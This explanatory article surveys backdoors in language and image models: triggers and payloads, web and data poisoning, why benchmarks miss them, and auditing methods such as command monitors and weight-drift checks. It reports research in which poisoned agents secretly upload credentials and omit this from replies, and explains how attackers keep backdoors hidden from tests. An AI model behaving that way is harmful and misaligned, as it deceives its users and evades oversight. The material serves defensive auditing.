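# Backdoors in generative models: why they survive fine-tuning and benchmarks, and how to audit for them

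## What a backdoor in a generative model is and who can plant one

A backdoor in a generative model is a behaviour that someone has planted and that appears only under a condition they chose. The condition is called the trigger, and what the model then does is called the payload. Generative models produce text, images or speech, and most people who use one did not train it. They download an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter), often in a third party's adapted version. They judge it mostly by how it does on tests, and a backdoored model can do well on all of them.

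Suppose a law firm downloads a free model that summarises contracts. The model matches the well-known original on public benchmarks. Two associates spend a week comparing its summaries with their own and find only a few clumsy sentences, so the firm starts using it. But whenever a particular leasing company is a party to the contract, the model leaves the termination penalty out of the summary. The firm's tests didn't reveal this because none of the test contracts involved that company.

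*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) brought the idea to modern neural networks. Its street-sign classifier mistook a stop sign for a speed-limit sign when a particular sticker was on it, but lost less than 1% of its accuracy on ordinary images. The paper assumes a buyer who accepts any model that reaches a target accuracy on a private set of test images, which is roughly what the law firm did.

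### A conditional policy

For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the definition as a conditional policy. Given an input x, a model assigns a probability p(y | x) to every possible output y. The model has a backdoor with trigger T if

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) when x contains T, and

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) when it does not,

where p_b is the baseline behaviour and p_t the target behaviour, usually a malicious one. These are distributions because a generative model samples its outputs. The payload may be one fixed sentence, in which case p_t puts nearly all its probability there. It may also be a tendency, such as writing code with security holes, and then no two triggered outputs need look alike and somebody has to judge each of them.

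The condition "contains T" suits a trigger that is a phrase. For a date or a topic, a yes-or-no question about the input x works better. Here x covers everything the model receives: the user's words, the standing instructions an operator puts before them (the system prompt), any documents the software fetches, and, for a speech model, the recording. In the law firm's case, the question is whether the leasing company is a party to the contract.

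"Conditional policy" is too broad a definition on its own, because any useful model behaves differently under many conditions. For example, it answers French questions in French. A condition is a backdoor when somebody chose it and the people relying on the model don't know about it and would object if they did.

The formula is also too strict, because part of a trigger can be enough to set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of a five-token trigger (tokens are the word fragments that language models work with). In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the payload about half the time. Models with 8 billion parameters produced the payload at high rates when three or more of the five tokens were present, while a third model family resisted partial triggers better. There was no clear pattern by model size or training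 method. This helps auditors somewhat, since a guess that only partly matches the trigger may expose the backdoor.

### Three numbers, and what they leave out

Nearly all backdoor studies report some version of three measures. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false activation rate is the share of untriggered inputs on which it appears. Clean performance is how well the model performs ordinary tasks without the trigger.

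Suppose a researcher knows the law firm's trigger and tests the model on 200 contracts that involve the leasing company and 1,000 that don't. The researcher also has a clean control, a model trained the same way but without the poisoned examples (the training items that link trigger to payload). All the counts are invented.

| | Suspect model | Clean control |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered contracts | 200 | 200 |
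| Summaries of these that omit the penalty | 184 | 6 |
| Untriggered contracts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Summaries of these that omit the penalty | 31 | 30 |
| Untriggered summaries that a reviewer rates accurate | 912 | 915 |

The suspect model's attack success rate is 184/200, or 92%. Its false activation rate is 31/1,000, or 3.1%, and its clean performance is 91.2%. The control omits the penalty in 3% of summaries, whether or not the leasing company appears, because summarisers sometimes leave things out. So about 89 of the 92 percentage points come from the backdoor, and almost none of the 3.1% false activation rate does.

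A buyer doesn't know the trigger and usually has no clean model for comparison. If the leasing company appears in one contract out of 500, a random sample of 1,000 contains about two triggered contracts. The buyer should then expect about 33 omissions, compared with 30 from a clean model, but the count varies by about five between samples by chance alone.

Results from different studies may not be directly comparable because the studies count different things. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, report "clean accuracy", which is the share of untriggered outputs without the payload. This is one minus the false activation rate, not a measure of clean performance. They add a useful fourth number, near-trigger accuracy, which is how often the model behaves normally when the input contains a similar-looking but wrong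 trigger. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, give the model 32 attempts at each prompt and count a success if any attempt contains the payload. That is a fair way to measure the risk from a model that runs all day, but a payload that appears in one attempt out of 100 would score about 28%.

### Jailbreaks, injections and infected files

People use "backdoor" loosely for several other problems with a model, which need different checks. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker has to control, which is a good way to tell these problems apart.

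To plant a backdoor, an attacker must first control either some of the model's training data (NIST calls this data poisoning) or its parameters (model poisoning). Jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections leave the parameters unchanged. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who only needs to send prompts that get around the restrictions on the model's output. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party, who needs control of a web page or document that the model will process for someone else and hides instructions in it.

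Backdoors can overlap with jailbreaks and prompt injections. A backdoor's payload can be a jailbreak, as in NIST's description of trigger words that unlock forbidden answers to any request. An attacker can also deliver a trigger the way an injection arrives, on a page that the model opens. If a clean control model is available, running the same input through it helps to distinguish a trigger from an injection, because injected instructions may well affect the control too, whereas a trigger should not. Hu and colleagues made this comparison, and their clean models did not produce the payload on any triggered prompt.

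Malicious code in a model file is a separate problem from a backdoor in the model's weights. A model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that turns those numbers into outputs. Microsoft points out in a plain-language account of its backdoor research that an attacker can tamper with either. Code hidden in a model file may run as soon as somebody loads it, and malware scanners are designed to catch that. A backdoor in the weights contains no code, so a file can pass the scan and still hold one. The backdoor's payload can still lead to code running on the user's machine if the model is an agent, meaning one that issues commands or uses tools. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026) describes that danger for coding agents, where attackers can introduce the backdoor through poisoned datasets or poisoned checkpoints (saved versions of a model's parameters).

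Fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a task, can also weaken a model's refusals for all kinds of requests without any trigger, sometimes even when the data are harmless. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this safety alignment drift and distinguish it from backdoors, though one attack can cause both. Ordinary safety tests detect drift but generally miss backdoors.

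### Kinds of trigger

A trigger can be anything a model can detect in its input. Li and colleagues list single tokens, long text templates, topics, cues from other languages and even numerical vectors fed to the model directly instead of as text. They conclude that a trigger is better thought of as a class of patterns than as a string. An auditor wants to know how hard the trigger is to guess.

Rare strings come first because the auditor knows what sort of object to look for, can search for it with a program, and may need to find only part of the string. Nobody will find one by luck, since a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² sequences of five. A rare string is also inconvenient for the attacker, who has to get it into the model's input after deployment.

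A trigger can also consist of ordinary words, such as a name, a product or a common phrase. An auditor can test every word in a dictionary, but 50,000 words make over a billion pairs, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier work that scattered the parts of a trigger over the instruction and the text it applies to. NIST, writing about classifiers, calls backdoors the only attacks that require control of both the training data and the inputs at the time of use. Ordinary words remove the second requirement, because the victims type the trigger themselves. In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, the trigger was a company's name in a file path, so that work on the target's own machine would supply it. Even so, the payload appeared in 0.0% of samples on ordinary command-line requests.

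A backdoor can use the date as its trigger. Many operators put the current date in the system prompt, so a model could be trained to misbehave on any day after 1 March, and an audit that finishes in February would not detect it. Dates are easy to enumerate, and repeating the tests with false ones takes little effort, but the auditor has to think of doing so. Souly and colleagues cite a variant triggered by future events, which an auditor would have to test with text about things that haven't happened yet.

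A topic trigger has no fixed string to search for, because a question about a given company or election can take thousands of forms and the trigger should respond to most of them. Writing style and sentence structure, which have also served as triggers in work that Souly and colleagues cite, pose the same problem. If the payload is a slanted opinion, a topic backdoor looks very much like an ordinary bias that the model picked up from its training data. The difference is whether somebody put it there on purpose, and an auditor can't determine that from the outputs alone.

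Hardest of all are properties of the user or the setting: the speaker's voice, the customer whose systems host the model, signs that the model is in real use and not on a test bench. Here the auditor's own arrangements can make the condition false in every single test, and adding more tests of the same sort doesn't help. (Not every exotic backdoor works as advertised, to be fair. Earlier work had reported that backdoors carry over from one language to others almost perfectly in larger models; Li and colleagues tried it on models of 1 to 4 billion parameters and it failed entirely.)

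### Who can plant one

The attacker with the least access is someone who publishes text on the web. Pretraining, the first and by far the largest stage of a language model's training, uses text that crawlers collect from public sites, where anyone can publish. This attacker doesn't need access to the developer's systems but can't control which pages the developer keeps. NIST describes a shortcut for datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, in which an attacker buys some of the listed domains and changes what they serve. Developers can detect these changes if the dataset's publisher also releases cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints of the original content.

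A supplier of fine-tuning data can plant a backdoor by getting poisoned examples into a dataset, without any access to the model. Developers often buy this data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, although Souly and colleagues note that the practical feasibility of this is much less well studied than that of poisoning web data. They cite an attack in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make a model treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A customer of a company that offers fine-tuning as a service can also upload poisoned data and get back a backdoored model without ever seeing its parameters.

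In both cases the model's publisher may be honest. Bullwinkel and colleagues also allow for accidental backdoors, where a well-meaning developer unknowingly includes a poisoned dataset. Choosing a reputable publisher therefore addresses the risk that the publisher is the attacker, but not the risk that someone else planted a backdoor.

A dishonest publisher controls the model's data, training and parameters, as well as its documentation and advertised test scores. The publisher can do this without a laboratory by starting from somebody else's good model. Priyadarshini (2026), in *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*, reports that a security researcher poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100.

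An insider or an intruder can plant a backdoor without training the model, by editing its parameters directly. This requires write access to a stored checkpoint between the end of training and the download, and enough knowledge of the model to know which numbers to change. The evidence on how well this works is mixed. Li and colleagues found that weight-editing attacks that had succeeded on earlier models were much less effective on recent open ones. A few months later, TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* described how Microsoft researchers had planted a backdoor in a language model by modifying a handful of dormant neurons. It seems safer to assume that the older methods are outdated than that weight editing no longer works.

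The last group is people who make add-ons and conversions. An adapter is a small file of parameter changes that specialises a base model, and hobbyists and companies share them freely. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only an account on a sharing platform and users willing to download the file. The base model can be clean, because the backdoor is in the adapter. Compressed copies store the parameters at lower precision so that the model fits on a smaller machine. They deserve the same suspicion, because whoever makes one writes a new parameter file and has as much control over its contents as the original publisher had.

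### How many poisoned documents it takes

Poisoning large models through web text used to look impractical because earlier experiments assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, typically 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so the attacker would need to supply more poisoned text as models grew. For a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens, 0.1% is 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used.

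They tested that assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for efficient training. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in each training set. To separate the effect of the amount of data from that of model size, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times. The poisoned documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish, in the form of random tokens, after the trigger.

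The test had each model continue 300 held-out passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable the tokens in a text are, so gibberish scores high. A rise of 50 already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while with 100 the attack failed at every size. The attack with 250 documents worked about as well on the largest model as on the smallest, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, compared with 0.0035% of the smallest's.

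The number of poisoned documents matters and their share of the training data hardly does, likely because clean documents don't weaken what the model learns from poisoned ones. Ordinary text almost never contains the trigger string, so another billion tokens of it provide almost no evidence about what should follow the trigger. How well the model learns the association depends on how many times training adjusts its parameters on a poisoned example. Larger models also learn more from each example, which may make up for any dilution.

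Further experiments fit this account. Souly and colleagues gave a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters a different backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success tracked the number of poisoned examples the model had seen so far. When they packed many poisoned examples into the same training step, the model needed more of them in total, as expected if the number of separate steps matters. They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter chat model to drop its refusals when a trigger was present, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 again made little difference to the attack. Continued training on clean text did slowly weaken the German backdoor, however, so dilution has some effect, and the paper's title accordingly uses the term "near-constant".

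How far 250 documents would get a real attacker is much less certain. Gibberish is about the simplest payload there is. The researchers chose it because they could measure it straight after pretraining, and they didn't put those models through the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic, which took part in the study, says in its own account that it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work had found harder to plant. The results of Hu and colleagues suggest some caution as well. They wanted an agent to run a specific command after a full course of clean later training, and 2,500 poisoned documents achieved this on just 1.4% of prompts, with 32 attempts at each, in a single training run. (They used the same amount of text throughout, so their experiment can't say whether count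 or share was to blame.)

Anthropic suspects that attackers have always been limited more by getting documents into the training data than by the number of documents they need. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how hard this is using comments under web articles. It found comment sections on 3.4% of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to discard junk. Together, these rates mean that about 0.13% of attempts succeed, so an attacker who wants 250 documents in the training data has to try roughly 190,000 pages. This estimate favors the attacker because it assumes that every page with comments is open to posting. Even so, automated posting could cover that many pages, and Graf and colleagues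 conclude that the route is feasible. They also tried advertisements, which failed because their content never reaches the extracted text.

Some developers have a language model rewrite crawled text before training on it. Graf and colleagues also tested this step and found that it removed gibberish attacks of the kind Souly and colleagues used to get the 250-document figure, but about two thirds of the false claims written in normal prose kept their meaning.

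## What benchmark scores can and cannot rule out

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a model's score is its average over the tasks. Buyers choose models by these scores, so anyone who plants a backdoor wants to keep the scores unchanged, which ordinary training makes fairly easy.

### Why the scores stay where they were

Training adjusts a model's parameters θ to reduce a loss, a number that is high when the model gives low probability to the answers in its training data. An attacker who mixes clean and poisoned examples reduces two losses at once:

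L(θ) = L_clean(θ) + λ · L_backdoor(θ)

The first term is low when the model answers normally on inputs without the trigger, and the second is low when it produces the payload on inputs with the trigger. The weight λ sets how much the payload counts relative to normal behaviour. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) uses λ in this form.

The two goals hardly interfere with each other. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) explains why with the example of a model that learns to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present. The clean and poisoned requests differ only by the trigger, but their answers are opposite. Since the trigger almost never occurs in natural text, the easiest way to lower the loss on poisoned examples is to learn a shortcut from trigger to payload that ignores the rest of the input. The clean examples reinforce the normal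 answer. They also help keep accidental activations rare, a further goal that Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, attributes to attackers.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives a small example in which a model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. A poisoned version does the same, except that it agrees with the user whenever a certain short phrase comes before the question. Its attack success rate is close to 100%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions is still about 88%. A benchmark of 10,000 ordinary questions would measure only that accuracy and not the backdoor, because none of the questions would include the phrase.

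### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose a share q of the test items contains the trigger, and each item scores between 0 and 1. If the backdoored model and its clean control behave alike on all the other items, then only the triggered ones can separate their scores:

|score of control − score of suspect| = q × |average difference on triggered items| ≤ q

For the law firm's summariser, where the leasing company appears in one contract out of 500, the backdoor can change the score by at most 0.2 percentage points. Random variation can easily hide a change that small. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has about 14,000 questions, and a score of 75% on it has a standard error of about 0.37 points. Even when the benchmark includes triggered items, the score may not change at all, because the payload need not make the scored answer wrong.

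If a fraction q of inputs contain the trigger, the chance that n randomly chosen items contain none is (1 − q)^n. When q is 1/500, a test of 1,000 contracts misses the leasing company about 13.5% of the time. If the trigger occurs in one input out of a million, a test of 10,000 items misses it 99% of the time. Trying every five-token string from a vocabulary of 32,000 would take about a billion years at a million tries a second, although triggers that work when only partly matched make the search smaller.

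Suppose an auditor reads all 10,000 outputs, looking for the payload itself and not just a lower score, and finds nothing. If the payload's true rate is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)^10,000. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/10,000, so the auditor can rule out any higher rate with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same "rule of three" for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the upper limit as 3/n when none of n patients had the effect, and warns that finding no cases doesn't show that a treatment is harmless.

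With a bound of 0.03%, a service that handles a million requests a day could still produce up to 300 payloads daily. The bound also covers only inputs like the ones tested, so no number of tests in February can bound the rate of a payload that triggers only in March. Matsuoka adds that the trigger may depend on the tools an agent has or on what it has stored over several conversations, in which case testing the model in a chat window can't show how it will behave inside an agent.

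Some backdoors would escape any feasible amount of this testing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The bank checks the classifier's accuracy on held-out applications, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing a few digits. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that no one without the key can feasibly find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. This result is about classifiers, and attackers can get past a benchmark with simpler backdoors.

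### SilentCall: 18 benchmarks and a date trigger

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) tested benchmarks directly. They backdoored agents that do software work by issuing shell commands, starting from two Qwen3 models (an open-weight family from Alibaba) with 4 and 8 billion parameters. The trigger is a year chosen by the attacker. When the system prompt gives that year as the date, the agent issues the command the task calls for and a second one that uploads the user's credentials.

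Each training conversation had two copies, one with an earlier year and no other changes, and one with the trigger year and the extra command. The researchers trained the clean control on only the earlier-year copies. They made three poisoned versions of each model size, two of which had an additional stage of reinforcement learning (training by reward) that made little difference.

The six poisoned agents issued the malicious command in 99.6% to 99.9% of 1,000 triggered conversations that they hadn't seen, compared with at most 0.6% of 1,000 untriggered ones. They got the user's intended command right in 88.0% to 89.7% of ordinary conversations, slightly more often than the controls. No triggered reply mentioned the upload, so a user reading the replies would not have learned of it. This omission came from the poisoned data, in which the replies were copied from the clean conversations.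 When the researchers placed the same upload in the history of an unmodified base model, it mentioned the upload more than 90% of the time.

They then ran 18 benchmarks covering knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The table gives the average and the four safety-related scores, in per cent, and includes the poisoned version that had no reinforcement learning.

| | 4B base | 4B clean control | 4B poisoned | 8B base | 8B clean control | 8B poisoned |
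|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 18 | 52.1 | 44.9 | 45.5 | 55.5 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| TruthfulQA | 57.0 | 52.0 | 48.5 | 67.0 | 55.3 | 55.6 |
| BBQ | 87.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 92.3 | 84.6 |
| XSTest | 77.7 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 78.3 | 84.0 | 86.4 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 42.4 | 28.7 | 25.5 | 42.2 | 35.4 | 33.0 |

The poisoned 4B model scored 6.6 points below the original Qwen3, and the other two poisoned versions scored 6.5 and 5.9 points below it. The clean control lost 7.2 points without any poison, because fine-tuning a small model on a narrow job made it worse at other things. A buyer who compared the poisoned model with the original might well get suspicious, but couldn't tell that loss from the effect of a backdoor. Comparing it with the clean control isolates the backdoor's effect, since both models were fine-tuned for the same job. On the 8B model, neither comparison shows anything.

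The averages conceal some large differences. On HellaSwag, which asks for the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, the poisoned models scored below their controls by 10.7 points at 4B and 4.7 at 8B. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, the poisoned 4B model beat its control by 18.9 points. The paper's statement that the attack "leaves no trace on standard benchmarks" is therefore a bit too strong. But there was only one control per size, and the poisoned models trained for about twice as many steps because they had twice the data, so nobody can tell from these runs whether poison, longer training or luck moved the individual scores. A buyer without a control also wouldn't have known which scores differed.

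### Why safety benchmarks miss triggers too

Tests of honesty and bias might reveal a backdoor if training on malicious examples also damages a model's behaviour more generally. Pallakonda and colleagues checked for such damage with four benchmarks. TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs test for social stereotypes, and XSTest measures whether a model refuses harmless requests.

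None of the four benchmarks reliably separated the poisoned models from the controls. At 8B, the clean control scored 11.7 points lower than the base model on TruthfulQA, and the poisoned model scored within 0.3 points of the control. The poisoned models scored higher on XSTest, whereas general damage would be expected to lower their scores. The largest gap was 7.7 points, on BBQ at 8B, but the BBQ gap at 4B was 1.6 points. With a single control, the researchers couldn't rule out ordinary variation between training runs.

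All four benchmarks average over ordinary questions, on which the backdoored model has been trained to act like a clean one. A bias questionnaire's score also wouldn't reflect an uploaded password, even if someone ran the questionnaire with the date that triggers the backdoor.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found the same blind spot in models where nobody had deliberately set a trigger. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on harmless chat mixed with insecure code, which can make a model give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They asked it eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. It gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when insecure code made up 90% of the mix. When they added a system prompt with instructions to format the answer as Python code, the rate rose to 25.0%. With the same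 prompt and only 20% insecure code in the mix, the rate was 22.3%.

In another experiment, 20% of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model matched the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. None of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

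These results suggest that safety testers should vary the format, subject and system prompt of their questions as well as the date. A condition close to the trigger may be enough to bring out the behaviour.

Other studies support SilentCall's main finding. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that backdoored versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta's open-weight models, kept about the same scores on standard benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. Matsuoka describes a backdoor that made agents send stored user information to an outside server. It activated on more than 94% of triggered requests, while scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell by less than 1%. Image-quality scores are also averages over ordinary requests, so they have the same weakness.

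The best-known demonstration is older and provides much weaker evidence. In *PoisonGPT* (2023), Huynh and Hardouin described how their company, Mithril Security, had edited a single fact in the open model GPT-J-6B so that it named the wrong person as the first on the moon. They uploaded it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter away from the real developer's. The edited model's accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, differed from the original's by 0.1%. That was the only benchmark they reported, and there is no reason to expect a test of toxic language to detect a mistake about the moon landing. The company was also promoting a product for proving where models come from. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, Huynh called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact", though it does show how little effort a look-alike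 upload takes.

### Three checks that did find the backdoor

Pallakonda and colleagues also tried three methods that succeeded where the benchmarks had failed. These methods need very different kinds of access.

Anyone who runs an agent can inspect its commands before they execute. This needs no access to the model's parameters and no knowledge of the trigger, because the payload does no harm until the agent issues it as a command. The researchers used a small classifier to label each command as safe, warning or critical. For each critical command, a language model read the conversation and judged whether the user's request warranted it. They tested this on 10,007 commands, 3,181 of them malicious.

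The classifier alone caught every malicious command, taking about 4 milliseconds per command, but it also marked 16.35% of the legitimate ones as critical. The second stage cut false alarms to 1.73% and took about half a second per command on average. At that rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would still have about 17 of them blocked. A smaller judge model missed two uploads that the classifier had caught. In both cases the user happened to be asking about cloud-storage credentials, so the malicious command looked relevant.

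All 3,181 malicious commands were the same command placed in different conversations. The 100% detection rate therefore means that the monitor consistently recognised one payload, and the researchers were right not to give a confidence interval. This kind of monitor also can't help the law firm, because the firm's summariser leaves out a sentence and issues no commands.

The second check, high-temperature sampling, requires the model's weights and enough computing power to run it many times. Temperature controls how randomly the model picks the next token. At temperature 0, it always picks the most likely one. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds between any two tokens, so a token that was 10,000 times less likely than the most likely one becomes only 100 times less likely. The model can then produce a payload that it has learned to withhold on ordinary prompts.

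The poisoned agents issued the malicious command on 0% to 0.6% of untriggered prompts at temperature 0, and on 2.1% to 4.1% at temperature 2. The clean controls never issued it in 12,000 high-temperature trials, which by the rule of three puts their true rate below 0.025%. The researchers proposed flagging any model that issues the command in more than 0.5% of 3,000 trials. This threshold flagged all six poisoned models and neither control.

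However, they recognised the payload by searching for its text, which they knew because they had written it. An auditor would need a general detector of malicious commands. Pallakonda and colleagues suggest their own classifier but didn't test it in this role, and its false alarms would be a serious problem. Even the two-stage version wrongly flags 1.73% of legitimate commands, nearly the rate at which payloads leak at temperature 2. An auditor might do better by looking for an odd command that recurs, such as an upload to the same unfamiliar address.

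The third check, weight drift, measures how far fine-tuning has moved the parameters from the base model. Some movement is normal, so the auditor also has to train a clean control for comparison. The researchers compared each table of weights with its original using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and took the highest value in the model. This statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of two sets of numbers. At 4B, the highest value was 0.0067 for the poisoned model and 0.0030 for the control, a ratio of 2.20. At 8B, it was 0.0410 for the poisoned model and 0.0280 for the control, a ratio of 1.46.

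Part of this difference came from the poisoned models' longer training. After the same number of training steps, the ratios were 1.95 at 4B and 1.25 at 8B. The researchers had suggested treating anything above 1.3 as suspicious, so the poisoned 8B model would have passed on this measure. They rely instead on a comparison of the models' internal activity, which separated the poisoned model from the clean one clearly at 8B but barely at 4B. They had only one clean control per size, so they couldn't estimate how much drift varies among clean models.

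Access is the larger obstacle, because building the control requires the base checkpoint, the publisher's training recipe and the clean part of the training data (or a good substitute). Pallakonda and colleagues think model hubs could build it, but they didn't test how inaccurate the recipe could be before the comparison stopped working, and a dishonest publisher can misstate it.

All three results come from two sizes of one model family, with one trigger and one payload. The payload is a fixed command that no clean model would issue, so it is very easy to recognise. A slanted opinion or a subtle code bug would be much harder to detect with the first two checks.

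### Backdoors that do move scores

Benchmarks can catch the work of less skilled attackers. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models from six open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with a clean control for every configuration. The payloads included dropping refusals, adopting a hostile tone, labelling harmful requests as safe and disparaging one named person. For every attack, the average score on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points of the control, but TruthfulQA scores differed by up to 10 points. TruthfulQA scores rose in the models that adopted a hostile tone or disparaged one person, and fell in those that dropped refusals.

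Hughes and colleagues conclude that defenders can use routine benchmark monitoring to spot tampering, but this works only for defenders who have the matched control. In SilentCall, benign fine-tuning moved the 8B model's TruthfulQA score by 11.7 points, more than the largest shift that Hughes and colleagues attribute to a backdoor. Few buyers would also treat an increase in truthfulness as a warning sign.

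Leaks are easier to spot because the tester doesn't need a control. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to answer harmful requests only when the trigger was present, but without it their 8B model still complied with 23% of such requests and their 12B model with 45%. An ordinary safety test would be enough to reject both models, though the tester wouldn't learn that there was a trigger.

The SilentCall experiments show how a backdoor can come to fire without its trigger. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data separately across 161 training runs. Of the 36 working backdoors trained on no more poisoned examples than clean ones, 31 fired on at most 2% of untriggered prompts, compared with only 7 of the 27 trained on more poisoned examples than clean ones. In the runs with the least clean data, the typical model issued the malicious command on 94% of untriggered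 prompts, which anyone checking its commands would have noticed within minutes.

Trying too hard to hide a backdoor can also damage the model. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to stay close to the original's internal activity on clean inputs, which should make tampering harder to detect. This worked for the hostile-tone payload in most of the smaller models. In the 8B model, it destroyed the backdoor and much of the model's ability. The model's HellaSwag score fell from about 78% to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options.

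Attackers can also see such failures, because the benchmarks are public. In one SilentCall setting, four runs that differed only in their random seed ended with almost identical training losses but attack success rates between 23% and 99.7%. An attacker can train several versions, run the usual benchmarks on each, and publish one that has a working backdoor and good scores. A private test set makes this harder because the attacker can't test models on unpublished questions. It may catch a backdoor that affects answers even without the trigger and that the public tests missed, but if none of its questions contain the trigger, a careful attacker's model will still pass.

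## How to check an image generator

Quality scores for image generators miss triggers for the same reason language benchmarks do. An auditor also has no single correct image to compare an output with, because thousands of different pictures could suit one prompt. The checks worth running depend on which part of the model holds the backdoor and how much of the picture the trigger changes.

### From prompt to picture

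Most text-to-image models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it bit by bit until a picture is left. Stable Diffusion, the open-weight family that nearly all backdoor studies use, works in four steps.

1. A text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token. Early versions have one encoder and Stable Diffusion 3 has three.
2. The software draws random noise, in the form of a small array of numbers (a latent) that stands for a full-sized picture.
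3. A denoising network estimates how much of the latent is noise and removes some of it. It repeats this, often about 50 times, and consults the prompt each time.
4. An image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

The network consults the prompt through cross-attention. Each position in the picture supplies a query and each token supplies a key and a value. With these stacked into matrices Q, K and V, and d the length of a key, the result is

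softmax(QKᵀ/√d) · V

The softmax gives each position in the picture a weight for every token, and these weights add up to 1. One token's weights across all positions form its attention map. The map for "horse" is normally strongest where the horse is.

A backdoored text encoder converts a triggered prompt into the vectors of a different prompt, and the rest of the model then works normally and draws that other prompt. An attacker can instead retrain the denoising network, or edit only the matrices that compute K and V. An adapter can make either kind of change. The decoder never receives the prompt, so a text trigger could reach it only through the latent. None of the attacks discussed here uses the decoder.

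### What the trigger changes

Suppose you prompt the model for a picture of a girl leading a horse across a field. A whole-image backdoor makes the model ignore the prompt and draw the attacker's scene. An object backdoor replaces the horse with a motorbike, a style backdoor makes the picture black and white, and an action backdoor makes the girl hit the horse. The last type of backdoor adds a mark, such as a logo in the corner. Someone who sees only one picture could easily mistake any of these except the first for an ordinary error or a quirk of the model.

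In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested every family of backdoor except inserted marks on Stable Diffusion 3 to find out how many of its three text encoders an attacker has to change. Changing one was enough to swap an object, while changing the style or action took two. Replacing the whole scene worked 70% of the time with two and 98% with all three. Clean encoders therefore don't reliably cancel the effect of a poisoned one. Training adapters with less than 0.2% of the encoders' parameters worked about as well as full retraining.

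### From odd characters to meanings

The early triggers were odd characters or words. In *Rickrolling the Artist* (2022), Struppek and colleagues retrained a text encoder to respond to a non-Latin character that looks like a Latin letter. In 2023, BadT2I retrained the denoising network on poisoned pairs of captions and pictures and could insert a patch, swap an object or change the style, while VillanDiffusion hid its backdoor in an adapter and typically produced one fixed image. EvilEdit (2024) needed no training data because it rewrote the cross-attention matrices directly.

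Newer triggers look like normal prompts. *Towards Invisible Backdoor Attack on Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the "invisible backdoor attack", or IBA, which responds to a rare sentence structure, whatever the words. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes SemBD, which responds to a particular combination of subject, action, object and scene, in any wording.

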